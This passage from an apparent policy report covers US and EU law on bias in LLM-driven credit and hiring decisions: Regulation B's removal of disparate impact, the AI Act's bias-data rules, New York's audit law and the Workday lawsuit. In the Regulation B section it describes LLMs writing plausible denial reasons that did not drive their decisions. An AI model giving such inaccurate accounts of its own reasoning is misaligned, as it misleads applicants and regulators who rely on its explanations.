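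The CFPB made that change in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April. The rule also removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which had included it since 1977. A neutral criterion is now unlawful under the regulation only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and someone designed or applied it with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by that trait. Because "advantaging" is included, an attempt to reduce bias could violate the rule, for example if a lender deliberately gave extra weight to certain neighbourhoods to approve more Black applicants. A lender might not violate it if its LLM penalised those neighbourhoods without anyone intending it.

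Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a spring 2026 report in which the bureau told Congress that it had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. The bureau defends the rule as faithful to the wording of ECOA, which, unlike Title VII, does not mention practices that "adversely affect" someone's status. NCLC replies that ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, that Congress modelled it on employment law that included disparate impact, and that regulators and courts accepted this reading for decades. Courts must now interpret the statute themselves and need not defer to the bureau.

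Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the District of Columbia, and two other organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. Mortgage lenders still face these claims, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on the subject. Borrowers can also use state law. Maryland strengthened its fair housing law in May 2026, and New Jersey adopted a disparate impact rule that the Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact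 rule*). The rule need not have that effect if a group-blind change would reduce the disparity, such as no longer giving the LLM the percentage of minority residents in a neighbourhood.

Lenders must still explain denials. Regulation B requires them to give specific principal reasons, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must also describe what the lender actually considered, which is difficult with an LLM because it can write a plausible reason that had no effect on its decision. In the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, the models' reasons matched the real lenders' reasons poorly, and anti-bias prompts made the use of the vague reason "Other" more unequal across groups. A lender can avoid the problem by using the LLM only to extract facts from documents and calculating the decision with a formula whose inputs the lender can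 report.

Mortgage lenders must also follow rules set by the companies that buy their loans. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae issued frameworks in December 2025 and April 2026 that require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. It is less clear how a vendor can meet this duty if it builds a hiring product on a closed-weight LLM and can't inspect the pretraining data. At a minimum, it can examine its own fine-tuning and test data.

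To find a racial gap, a vendor needs to know applicants' race, but EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. As adopted, the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work;
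- the provider restricts reuse and access, and applies safeguards such as pseudonymisation;
- nobody passes the data to other parties;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends;
- its records explain why it needed the data.

Sex and age are not among these specially protected categories, so a vendor can measure gender and age gaps under the ordinary data protection rules.

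A law that lets an auditor use ethnicity data does not thereby let a decision-maker use it. EU equality law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination, the counterparts of disparate treatment and disparate impact, and allows only limited positive action. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let an individual man's circumstances outweigh the preference. Software that always breaks ties in favour of women looks more like the rule rejected in *Kalanke*.

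The AI Act's duties for hiring and credit systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Data protection and equality law already apply.

### Who has to measure disparity

New York City requires employers to measure disparity but not to correct it. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The law sometimes lets auditors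 pool data from several employers, which can hide large gaps in individual jobs, as the pymetrics records show.

California relies more on liability. Regulations in force since 1 October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. They do not require an audit, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that finds a disparity and ignores it may therefore be in a worse legal position than its audit alone would suggest. As of 17 July 2026, California lawmakers were also considering bills that would require testing and transparency from employers and developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

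Employers have traditionally carried liability for biased selection, although the vendor usually controls the model, the scoring and the ranking. A lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens applicants for many large employers, tests whether the vendor can be liable too. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its software. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues note, a judge ruled that the company must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the algorithms discriminated. If the claims succeed, vendors will have a direct legal reason to measure disparity in each client's pipeline, including the effects of cut-offs the client chose.
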